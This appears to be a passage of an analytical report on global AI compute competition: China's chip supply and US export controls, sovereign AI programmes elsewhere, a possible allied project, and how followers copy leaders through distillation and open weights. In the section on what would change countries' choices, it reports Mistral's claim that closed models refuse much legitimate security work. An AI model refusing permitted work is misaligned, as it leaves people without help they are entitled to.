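Electricity is the least of China's constraints. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips draw about 23 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw roughly 150. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. That is over 3,000 times what the 100,000 chips would draw. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which do not run around the clock, but the margin is still enormous. Cheap electricity also makes it easier to use chips that need more power for the same work.

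Money is more of a problem for a series of runs than for a single run. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, 350,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $7 billion, before networking and buildings. Alibaba could afford this, since Chan reports that it plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 37 times Alibaba's annual average. Chinese developers also have less revenue to reinvest. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

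### American export rules in late 2026

The United States has repeatedly changed which chips China can buy. The first broad controls, in October 2022, set limits on both a chip's speed and its network connections. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed but had slower connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them before Washington closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its best chips. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, though this figure understates the H20's inference performance. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

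The current policy is looser. The government now licenses sales of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 exceeds the performance threshold in the export rules almost tenfold. Nvidia's newest chips and the most advanced chip-making machines remain off limits.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that officials approved licences for these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. If each chip has about the computing power of one H100, together they would match Huawei's entire 2026 output and increase the computing power inside China by almost half. They would also be better for training than Huawei's chips.

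Few of the approved chips have arrived. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July a senior American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so his bureau does not seem to have been the obstacle.

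The Chinese government also restricts the trade, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence probably covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. So Beijing could obtain much more computing power for a training run just by relaxing its import policy.

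### Could China pool its chips?

A government that treated a frontier model as a national project could take chips from many companies. Parrack lists this among the objections to relying on the American advantage. Judged only by total computing power, pooling would easily suffice for one run, because the 100,000 H100s in the opening example equal less than 6 percent of the computing power inside China.

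Combining the chips is harder. During training, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Nvidia and other makers use different software, connections and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without Nvidia's technical support, which makes large clusters of them harder to maintain.

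The government could get around much of this by dividing the work. It could reserve the big uniform Huawei or Nvidia clusters for the final run and use whatever chips are available for experiments, tests and inference, which do not need a single large cluster. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of Huawei's Ascend 950 series, available for much of a year, could support a mostly Chinese-made programme of Kimi K3's size. A programme the size of Grok 4's would need about 20 times as much computing, and companies would have to give up chips that now serve paying customers.

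Pooling would not keep China level with the leading American developers for long either. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents exceed what any single American developer had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would have passed 2.8 million about four months into 2026. Huawei's entire output for 2026 adds less than a third to the Chinese total.

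### Can efficiency replace chips?

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts credit efficiency for part of Chinese developers' recent progress. LongCat and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which save computing by sending each token through only a small part of the network. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimates that training would have taken 33 times as much computing if the model used them all. Chinese developers also save computing by storing numbers less precisely and by processing less of a long text at each step.

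Kimi K3 passed GPT-5's level 11 months later with about a third of GPT-5's estimated compute. Even if copying helped, a developer can reach last year's frontier with far fewer chips than the leader used.

Passing the current leader would be harder, because American developers can use the same methods on many more chips. Chan notes that American developers are also working on less precise number formats, and Chinese developers publish many of their techniques.

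The shift toward reinforcement learning may help Chinese chips more. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. Cunningham puts the GB300's advantage at three to five times in generating answers, compared with eight to ten times in training. Huawei's weakness in raw speed therefore matters less when reinforcement learning makes up more of a frontier programme.

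### Do export controls speed up Chinese supply?

Chan argues that American controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but pushed Beijing to put much more effort into making its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

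Huawei has also exceeded earlier expectations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000, though many contained foreign parts. But *China's AI Chip Deficit* also projected that even with four million chips in 2027, Huawei would have only 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power, because Nvidia is growing so quickly.

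Market share and revenue measure demand, but Huawei's immediate problem is supply. A ban on Nvidia chips brings Huawei customers, but Huawei cannot make more chips for them without more memory. The controls on memory and manufacturing equipment directly restrict this supply. Chan is probably right that the controls increased Chinese investment, though most of the benefit should appear towards the end of the decade. Nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls, and it already had ambitious plans for its chip industry in 2014.

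Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei depend heavily on memory:

| Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | Under 4% | Huawei uses up its foreign memory |
| 2028 | About 1 million | About 1% | Huawei has only Chinese HBM |
| 2028 | About 11 million | About 11% | Huawei also smuggles in ten times as much HBM, which Epoch considers implausible |
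| 2030 | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | China's memory industry expands faster than most analysts expect |

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic. It puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders, rather than the two estimated by Epoch AI, and says China could catch up around 2028. Epoch also expects the memory gap to narrow, with Nvidia's advantage in usable memory shrinking from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, so Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back almost as much as the memory shortage. Epoch's forecasts assume that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, until after 2030. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype, so a breakthrough could come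 earlier, but mass production would still be years away.

### One run or a series

Chinese developers could get enough computing power for one frontier run. A large Chinese company could probably train a model today with as much compute as GPT-5 used, and a company with state help could match Grok 4's training compute within about a year, especially with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they could use Chinese ones at extra cost.

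Keeping up year after year is much harder. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although data since early 2025 are sparse. If a developer started with a run the size of Grok 4's and quadrupled it every year, it would need the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in the first year, 800,000 in the second and 3.2 million in the third. That assumes it completes each whole programme in a year and serves no customers. The third programme would need more computing power than China now has at home and abroad combined. New chips would help, but if Epoch's forecast for Chinese memory is right, Huawei would still add only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028.

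American developers may not be able to keep up this growth either. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that frontier developers can keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If the largest runs only doubled each year, the third programme would need 800,000 H100s instead of 3.2 million. China could probably provide that many, but only by giving one developer a large part of its computing power.

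## Are developers outside the United States and China trying to reach the frontier?

Most developers outside the United States and China are not trying to reach the frontier. Apart from American-owned Google DeepMind in London, the closest is Mistral, a Paris company whose latest model took roughly as much training compute as the best Chinese ones. Even Mistral mainly wants to lead among open-weight models.

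Most of the other programmes are called "sovereign AI", a loose term for a country's control over the AI it depends on. The term covers three aims with very different costs. The first is to train a frontier model, which takes hundreds of thousands of chips and a new model every few months. The second is to train a good national model some way behind the frontier, which takes a few thousand chips and a capable research team. The third is to fill domestic data centres with chips and run foreign models on them, which takes no model research. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reports that 44 nations now have state-backed supercomputing clusters, but most of them can only be pursuing the two cheaper aims.

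The table lists a large domestically trained model for each country, though not necessarily the newest. The figures for planned capacity come mainly from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, and are based largely on announcements. Some of the announced sites may never be built, and foreign companies will use much of the capacity at others.

| Country | Home-trained model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Large sites planned | Main aim |
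|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral) | Mistral Large 4, 2026 | 1 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Up to 1 GW for Mistral by 2030 | Leading open-weight model |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 2026 | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 GW | National model |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 GW | Hosting, plus national models |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B, 2025 | No estimate | 3.5 GW | Hosting, plus Arabic models |
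| India | Sarvam 105B, 2026 | Under 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 GW | National model |
| Japan | PLaMo-100B, 2024 | 10<sup>24</sup> | Several sites of hundreds of MW | National model |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A, 2025 | No estimate | 3.6 GW | Business models and domestic computing |
| United Kingdom | None of comparable size | None | One site above 0.5 GW | Hosting and research |
| *For comparison: OpenAI* | *GPT-5, 2025* | *6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>* | | *Frontier model* |

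### Mistral

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 in October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch at its own data centres in Europe, using 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, says the training took roughly two months.

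Mistral gave no figure for training compute at the launch, but the hardware allows an estimate. A Blackwell GPU can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 2.5 times as many as an H100, so 3,800 of them at 40 percent utilisation would do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in two months. An estimate from the parameter count, using the 35 trillion tokens that Cunningham assumed for Kimi K3, gives about 10<sup>25</sup>. The number of GPUs is also slightly unclear, because Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, takes the 3,800 to be units with two GPUs each, which would double the hardware estimate to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

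On any of these figures, the run was about the size of GPT-4's in 2023 and one-twelfth to one-fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. It was also close to the 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> estimated for Kimi K3, which came out nearly three months before Large 4. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 placed tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of every other Western open-weight model but behind the leading Chinese ones. The size of the final run therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between Mistral and Moonshot. Better methods, more experiments or heavier use of stronger models' outputs could all explain it.

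Large 4 does better at programming. Franzen reports that it scored 62 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, compared with 61 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 57 for the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, though these scores depend on the software around each model. But Deutscher found Large 4 well behind GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding tests. Mistral could also still improve the model easily. According to Maier, three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28 to 41 percent.

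Mistral has far more computing power on order than it used for this run. In March, as Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, reported, it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. If all of them are Blackwells, they equal about 35,000 H100s, and the same arithmetic gives these times:

| Cluster | GPT-5-size run | Grok 4-size run |
|---|---|---|
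| Mistral's 3,800 GPUs | 200 days | 4.2 years |
| Mistral's 13,800 GPUs | 55 days | 14 months |

Mistral could soon put as much compute into a single training run as went into the best American model of August 2025. But it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and OpenAI was using about 50 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-lead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The four largest American technology companies plan to spend €3 billion every two days in 2026.

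Mistral's stated aim is somewhat ambiguous. Its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* promises more frontier research and more computing for "training powerful models". But it also argues that customers used to ask who had the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, described Large 4 as "at the frontier of open weight models" and told Franzen that larger models would follow. A company with this business can do well without having the best model, and it does not need to train every model it sells. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, its platform has also offered GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, since August.

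The same announcement includes plans for up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030. At the start of 2026, the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW and held roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1 GW would support about 700,000, or perhaps two or three times that with newer chips. This would be plenty for a programme the size of Grok 4's, which needs about 200,000 H100-equivalents for a year. But even if the largest programmes only doubled in size every year after 2025, one in 2030 would need 6.4 million.

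### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025, the European Commission announced AI gigafactories, large computing centres meant to train very large models. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe now plans seven of them for about €30 billion.

At the price Mistral paid, about €52,000 per GPU, that money would buy about 570,000 Blackwells, or 82,000 per site. One such site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks. All seven sites together would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The real numbers would probably be lower, since buildings and electricity also cost money.

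However, the plan does not create a developer to use the gigafactories, and Mistral is the only EU company that trains general models on anything like that scale. If the Commission divides each site among universities, start-ups and manufacturers, as seems likely, Europe will get many national or specialised models but no frontier training run. The sites will also open late, because large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing today and will have only a slightly higher share in 2031, even if most announced projects go ahead.

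### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates could have the computing power and money to become the exception. Its planned 5 GW of data centres would hold at least 3.3 million H100-equivalents, twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although American companies will use part of this capacity. The Gulf's wealth funds could also pay for a series of frontier training runs more easily than any European government. But the Emirates' own models have been modest. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023. In 2025 the university MBZUAI built its K2 Think model on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, but it has since trained a base model of its own.

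Saudi Arabia is focusing mostly on hosting models. HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi wealth fund, will run open-weight models from the American start-up Reflection AI on Saudi infrastructure, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). HUMAIN also agreed with Mistral in August to develop and localise advanced models. It offers a family of Arabic models called ALLaM, some early versions of which started from Meta's Llama 2. Saudi Arabia would probably not leave so much model development to foreign start-ups if it wanted to overtake OpenAI. The agreements better suit a country that wants Arabic services on its own soil and a share of the revenue from computing.

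### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea has the strictest rule about copying. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to train national models from scratch and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in rounds. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known developers, because its model reused a component from Qwen. The target is 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, so the government is openly asking for a close follower. A percentage target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because models with very different abilities can get similar scores on easy benchmarks.

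Korea could train larger models with the chips it expects. Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the government and four Korean companies. If these are Blackwells, they have the computing power of 650,000 H100s, and the government's own 50,000 could finish a Grok 4-size run in about four months. But the five buyers will share the chips, and manufacturers such as Samsung and Hyundai want them for factories and robots. The government's AI budget for 2026 is about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion), and only a small part of it goes to model training.

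Japan plans to spend about as much over a longer period. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government would provide ¥1 trillion (about $6.4 billion) over five years for a home-grown model with a trillion parameters, working with SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a developer that trained the earlier PLaMo-100B from scratch. The new model would be the same size as Large 4, so the plan would give Japan a respectable national model, likely to be used in robotics.

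India's public programme is smaller, at about $1.2 billion from 2024. The government selected the start-up Sarvam to build a national model, and Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch with Indian languages in mind. Three Indian sites planned at 1 GW or more would have hundreds of times the computing power needed to train that model, but nothing suggests that they are meant for one developer.

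### Canada and the United Kingdom

The Canadian developer Cohere and Canada's government are pursuing goals that don't require a frontier model. Cohere trains its own models and sells them mainly to businesses that want to run them privately. The government has put C$240 million from a C$2 billion strategy into Cohere's computing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, explains the country's preference for domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues.

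Britain hosts one of the world's best laboratories, Google DeepMind, but it is American-owned. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s, and would take seven years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The government plans to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, which would cut this to about four months, though Grok 4 will be long out of date by then. Britain has more influence through its AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' models.

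### What would change these choices

Losing access to American models completely would be the strongest push for developers elsewhere to try to reach the frontier. Some customers already face much milder limits on access. Mistral points out that closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 refuse much legitimate security work, and that losing a model during a cyberattack is itself a risk. Bello (2026) adds in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models are often unreleased, so foreign governments can neither use nor inspect them.

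Even then, a government that lost Claude could have Kimi K3 or Large 4 running in its own data centres within days, so training a frontier model would not be the obvious response. Nobody can withdraw published weights. The government would turn to frontier training only if the open models were too weak for something it badly needed, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing as well. An American halt to new training would differ from a cut-off because existing American models would stay on sale.

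Domestic data centres may also offer some protection, which is a reason to choose hosting over training. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

Falling costs help countries reach a fixed level of capability, but the frontier keeps moving. If it stopped, matching it would get cheaper every year, and more countries could afford to try. Cheap compute alone would not be enough, though. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which easily beat GPT-4, took about as much compute as Falcon 180B. Korea, Japan and the Emirates can already afford training runs of that size, but they have lacked Moonshot's methods, which are partly published, and its post-training.

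### A joint project among allies

One argument for pooling resources is that by 2030 a frontier training run may be too expensive for almost any company or country alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a run that year could take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. The compute would be 400 times Grok 4's. Belfield therefore proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would start with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at a few heavily secured sites, and members would get access to advanced chips in return for joining. Belfield argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company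 or state, but acknowledges that the case for it weakens if better algorithms make frontier models much cheaper or if more computing stops producing better models.

But an American-led project would not make the allies independent of Washington, because the United States could restrict the joint run if it restricted its own largest runs. The alternative is a project among the "middle powers", the countries below the two AI superpowers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

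On paper, developers outside the United States and China would have enough computing to train frontier models. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 Europe will have a little over 5 percent of the world's AI capacity and all other countries outside the United States and China about 11 percent. Together that slightly exceeds the 15 percent forecast for China. Public funding is much more limited. The EU's €30 billion and the Korean, Japanese, Indian and Canadian sums above total about $50 billion, mostly spread over several years and only partly for models, while the four American companies plan to spend that much in four weeks.

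The project would still depend on American chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the GPUs in these plans, and the US government decides who may buy them. The allies have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory. But they would be using it against the government that protects many of them militarily.

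Governments would also have to agree on where to put the cluster. Building seven gigafactories pleases more EU members than building one, but leaves fewer chips at each site. Members would then need to decide who may use the finished model and whether to publish its weights. They would also have to pay for a successor almost immediately, because even the best models lose the lead within a few months. A project that begins with a treaty and a pilot would struggle to keep that schedule unless the leading developers had paused.

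Governments show little sign of wanting to try. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition at the G7 summit, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) describes an alliance to set rules, and the meeting produced nothing binding. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, and Bello wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand a view of unreleased models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million in grants, emphasises chip supply, data centres, independent testing and verifying agreements.

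Private investors have come closer to a joint project than governments have. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round and Samsung led its latest, so a Dutch and a Korean chip industry supplier now own part of a French model developer. Mistral could get larger clusters through such partners without waiting for a treaty. But these investors will want models that sell, and so far models have not had to be the best in the world to do that.

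## How do developers copy leading models, and how much do they gain?

Moonshot built better models than Korean or Emirati developers with similar amounts of compute, and it used some methods that others had invented. A follower can read a leader's papers, rebuild a method that the leader kept secret, hire its staff, adapt its open-weight models, train on its models' outputs or steal its files. Training on outputs, or distillation, probably helps Chinese developers more than any other way of copying US developers. But it works much better for some abilities than for others, and estimates of its total contribution are based on limited evidence.

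### Papers and rebuilt methods

Every developer uses published research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates from 809 models that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. But leaders read the same papers as followers, so published methods reduce the compute everyone needs without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

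Even when a method is secret, knowing that it works helps other developers decide to put more people and chips on the problem. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, but several other developers had reasoning models within months of its announcement. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Earlier, academics who knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, built a rival within seven months. Their system scored 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

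Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

### Staff, purchased data and open weights

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but higher salaries mostly attract researchers to the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China may therefore lose more knowledge than it gains through hiring.

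Followers may also be able to buy some of the leaders' training data. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an article in the AI Proem newsletter, draws on conversations with people at AI companies in Beijing in early 2026. They described American laboratories paying about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the seller could not resell for a month or two. Chinese developers then allegedly bought part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. These accounts are unconfirmed and second-hand. If they are true, part of the Chinese lag comes from waiting for the resale restriction to end and then training on the data, and blocking access to American models would not stop these purchases.

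Using open weights is the most complete legal way to copy a model, because a follower can skip pretraining and use its chips for post-training. The strongest American models are closed, so followers now mostly copy one another this way. People in Beijing told AI Proem's writer that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3. That can be true only of the design, because Moonshot continued training from its own Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers could still borrow from one another.

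### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a leading developer's model weights would match that model at once and could train on its outputs without limit. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But building the next model would still be hard without the leader's data and training code.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls large-scale distillation "systematic industrial espionage". But it accuses Chinese developers of harvesting model outputs, not of stealing weights, and a developer with only outputs must still train its own model.

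### How distillation works

The word once had a narrower meaning. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to reproduce all the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens. If the teacher gave "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 4 percent, the student learned both numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal enough for this, so outsiders have to work with finished text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

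The follower first needs prompts that resemble the work its model should learn. For an agent, each prompt also needs a working environment, such as a software project with tests. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part today and that typical collections have had about a million prompts.

Next, the follower collects the teacher's answers. An answer that includes the teacher's reasoning is much more useful than one that gives only the result, because the student can learn the steps. Lambert thinks this is probably why Google stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

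The follower then filters the answers. A program can check most mathematics and code, and another model can grade the rest. Filtering matters because teachers make mistakes, and because training on even good answers sometimes makes a student worse in ways researchers don't expect. The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and developers of open reasoning models have often got better results from a smaller one.

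Finally, the student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in pretraining. This usually happens early in post-training or slightly before it. Reinforcement learning follows, which trains the student on its own attempts.

A teacher model can also write new tasks, clean up existing data or grade the student's attempts. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless data processing of this kind.

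### Which abilities transfer

DeepSeek published a well-documented example in January 2025. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one of advanced science (GPQA):

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
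| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The largest student, about a twentieth of R1's total size, came within ten points of it on every test. The smallest reached 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but did barely better than chance (25 percent) on GPQA. The table does not show how each Qwen model did before distillation, so the models may already have had some of these abilities, especially in mathematics.

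Much school mathematics depends on familiar methods, and a student model can pick up the habit of working step by step and checking its results from fairly few examples. Advanced science also requires a lot of knowledge, which small models have less room to store. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, tend to be worse at recalling facts.

Long tasks, such as those with 200 steps, are also difficult because the student's own early mistakes soon put it in situations that the teacher's successful examples never covered. The student has to learn through practice how to recover, which is one reason developers finish training with reinforcement learning.

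Distillation is especially useful when developers train a model in a new field. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding success, so a model that fails every problem learns nothing from it. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. Training on a stronger model's solutions could give a follower's model its first successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

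A student also gets no examples of tasks that the teacher refuses to do. One user quoted by thezvi suggested this could explain why Chinese models are weak at hacking, but thought weak reasoning was a more likely explanation.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether developers at such a disadvantage can keep up by inventing, replicating or distilling. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

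The essay argues that poorer developers have little advantage in inventing new methods. Scarcity pushes them to save compute, and a failed experiment wastes less in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek invented important methods under these conditions. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, leading companies pay more for talent, and some inventions, including the transformer (the basic design of today's language models), save more compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important inventions.

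Followers gain from copying, but leaders copy too. Economists have found that when other companies working on similar technologies raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Epoch AI notes that this finding isn't directly comparable, but the effect hardly seems large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

Of the three, distillation favors followers the most, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled Qwen models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would need, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. People preferred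 GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, although mini does much worse on some benchmarks.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a quarter, the follower would still have a 2.5-fold disadvantage. Leaders can also withhold their best models, and the follower still needs compute for its own reinforcement learning.

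Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese laboratory has about 3.5 times less computing power than its American counterpart. A fourfold saving from distillation would cover that gap for a single training run, but most of a developer's chips are used for experiments and serving customers, where distillation saves less.

Mertens and colleagues provide a statistical check. They assume that a model's score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, follows

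$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.79\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

The equation's last three terms capture progress shared by all developers, a developer's own "secret sauce" and the peculiarities of a single model. In the equation, ten times as much compute raises a score from 50 percent to 69 percent. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance in the earliest period and 88 percent in the latest. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much as small developers.

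The study leaves out reasoning models, however, and its data end in March 2025. Some of its compute figures are doubtful. It puts GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Even at the lowest prices and highest utilisation that Epoch AI normally assumes, such a run would cost almost $5 billion, about ten times Epoch's estimate for all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the doubtful figures and still found compute dominant at the frontier. Their "secret sauce" includes the use of teacher models, so the study cannot separate copying from invention.

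### Do followers skip the research?

If followers can skip many experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of a leader's. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares these with the estimated cost of the models they released. The last two rows here follow from its figures:

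| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
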